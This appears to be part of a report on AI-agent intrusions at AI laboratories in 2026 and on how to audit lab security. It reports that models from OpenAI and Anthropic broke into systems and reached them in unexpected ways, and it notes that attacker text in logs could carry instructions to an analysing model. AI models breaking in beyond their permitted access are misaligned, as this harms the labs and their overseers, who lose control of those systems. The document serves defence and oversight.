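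Elastic describes signs that an intruder is an AI agent. The agent may repeat a command that has already succeeded, follow a skilful attack with a malformed command, or search for the name of a benchmark. These signs can help responders understand an alert, but Elastic advises against using them on their own to block activity. A laboratory that sees the name of its benchmark in an intruder's searches should check its own agents first.

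### Choosing a model for forensics before it is needed

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the agents' recorded actions with leading models through commercial APIs. The logs contained real attack commands, so the requests were blocked by the providers' safety filters, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says it would normally take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company's environment.

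A research group should choose such a model in advance and try it on logs from an old incident or a practice attack. Groups without enough hardware can rent isolated machines if their data rules allow it. The model should have no internet access and no working credentials, because text that an attacker left in the logs could contain instructions for it.

The logs may also be incomplete. Hugging Face's later account, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers only the actions the company could recover from the agents' logs on a code sandbox. The next intruder may not leave such a record, which is another reason to keep central logs.

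### A checklist for an outside reviewer

A reviewer can learn more from watching a few tests than from reading a long security policy.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the group know what it runs? | A list of machines and owners, compared with the cloud bill | A list that nobody has compared with anything |
| Can a workload reach the internet? | A live test from an ordinary job, including through shared services | A network diagram, or a prompt that tells the agent it has no access |
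| How far would a stolen credential reach? | Permissions of several jobs that the reviewer picks, and a live attempt to read another team's file | "We follow least privilege" |
| Do leaked keys stop working? | Times of discovery, revocation and retesting for the last leak | The date on which someone deleted the file |
| Would anyone notice an intruder? | An unannounced use of a decoy credential, and the time until a person responds | A screenshot of the monitoring product |
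| Can an intruder edit the logs? | A failed attempt to delete a test entry from a workload | Logs stored on the machine they describe |
| Who can stop a run tonight? | A name, a phone call outside office hours and the result of the last drill | "The team would discuss it" |
| Does anyone read transcripts? | Screening results, and complete transcripts with their prompts, chosen by the reviewer | A few examples chosen by the laboratory |
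| Are contractors' systems as secure? | The same tests on the contractor's machines | A clause in the contract |
| Do repairs get finished? | Open exceptions with end dates, and proof of the fixes promised after the last incident | A list of planned improvements |

The reviewer should choose the samples, because an organization can easily prepare one good cluster for inspection. The agreement should also let the reviewer publish a list of what they couldn't examine.

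METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how much the terms of an investigation matter. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that it took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free API credits, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. OpenAI also invited METR back twice, which gave METR a more complete set of transcripts. The report is good evidence about the agents' conduct, but it can't show whether OpenAI's planned repairs work, because those repairs and OpenAI's own investigation were outside its scope.

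According to The Decoder, METR has since called for much deeper access in future investigations. It wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A review of security controls needs the staff interviews but usually not the training data. It also needs the exact prompts, which Forlini notes were missing from OpenAI's report.

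### The US auditing commitments

In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On December 3, the White House announced dates for carrying it out, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

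| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance |

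The controls should include monitoring to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models closely fit that description of unexpected access.

The dates are useful, but a company can meet the first auditing deadline by signing a contract. Stan points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. The commitments Stan lists also don't say what qualifications an auditor needs. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the question of who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and could profit from stricter requirements, but the question is still good. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company may write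 its own.

Anyone judging these audits in 2027 should therefore ask what the auditors tested. An audit limited to products for customers would miss the research clusters and the contractor's test range where the 2026 incidents began. Audits should also cover models that a company never intends to release, and auditors should be able to run tests without first telling the staff who watch for alerts.

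The accord doesn't apply to universities or smaller companies. Two university groups could, with written permission, swap administrators for a day each year and have each run the checklist on the other group's cluster. An administrator from another department may miss subtle flaws, but can check whether a forbidden connection works and whether anyone answers the phone.
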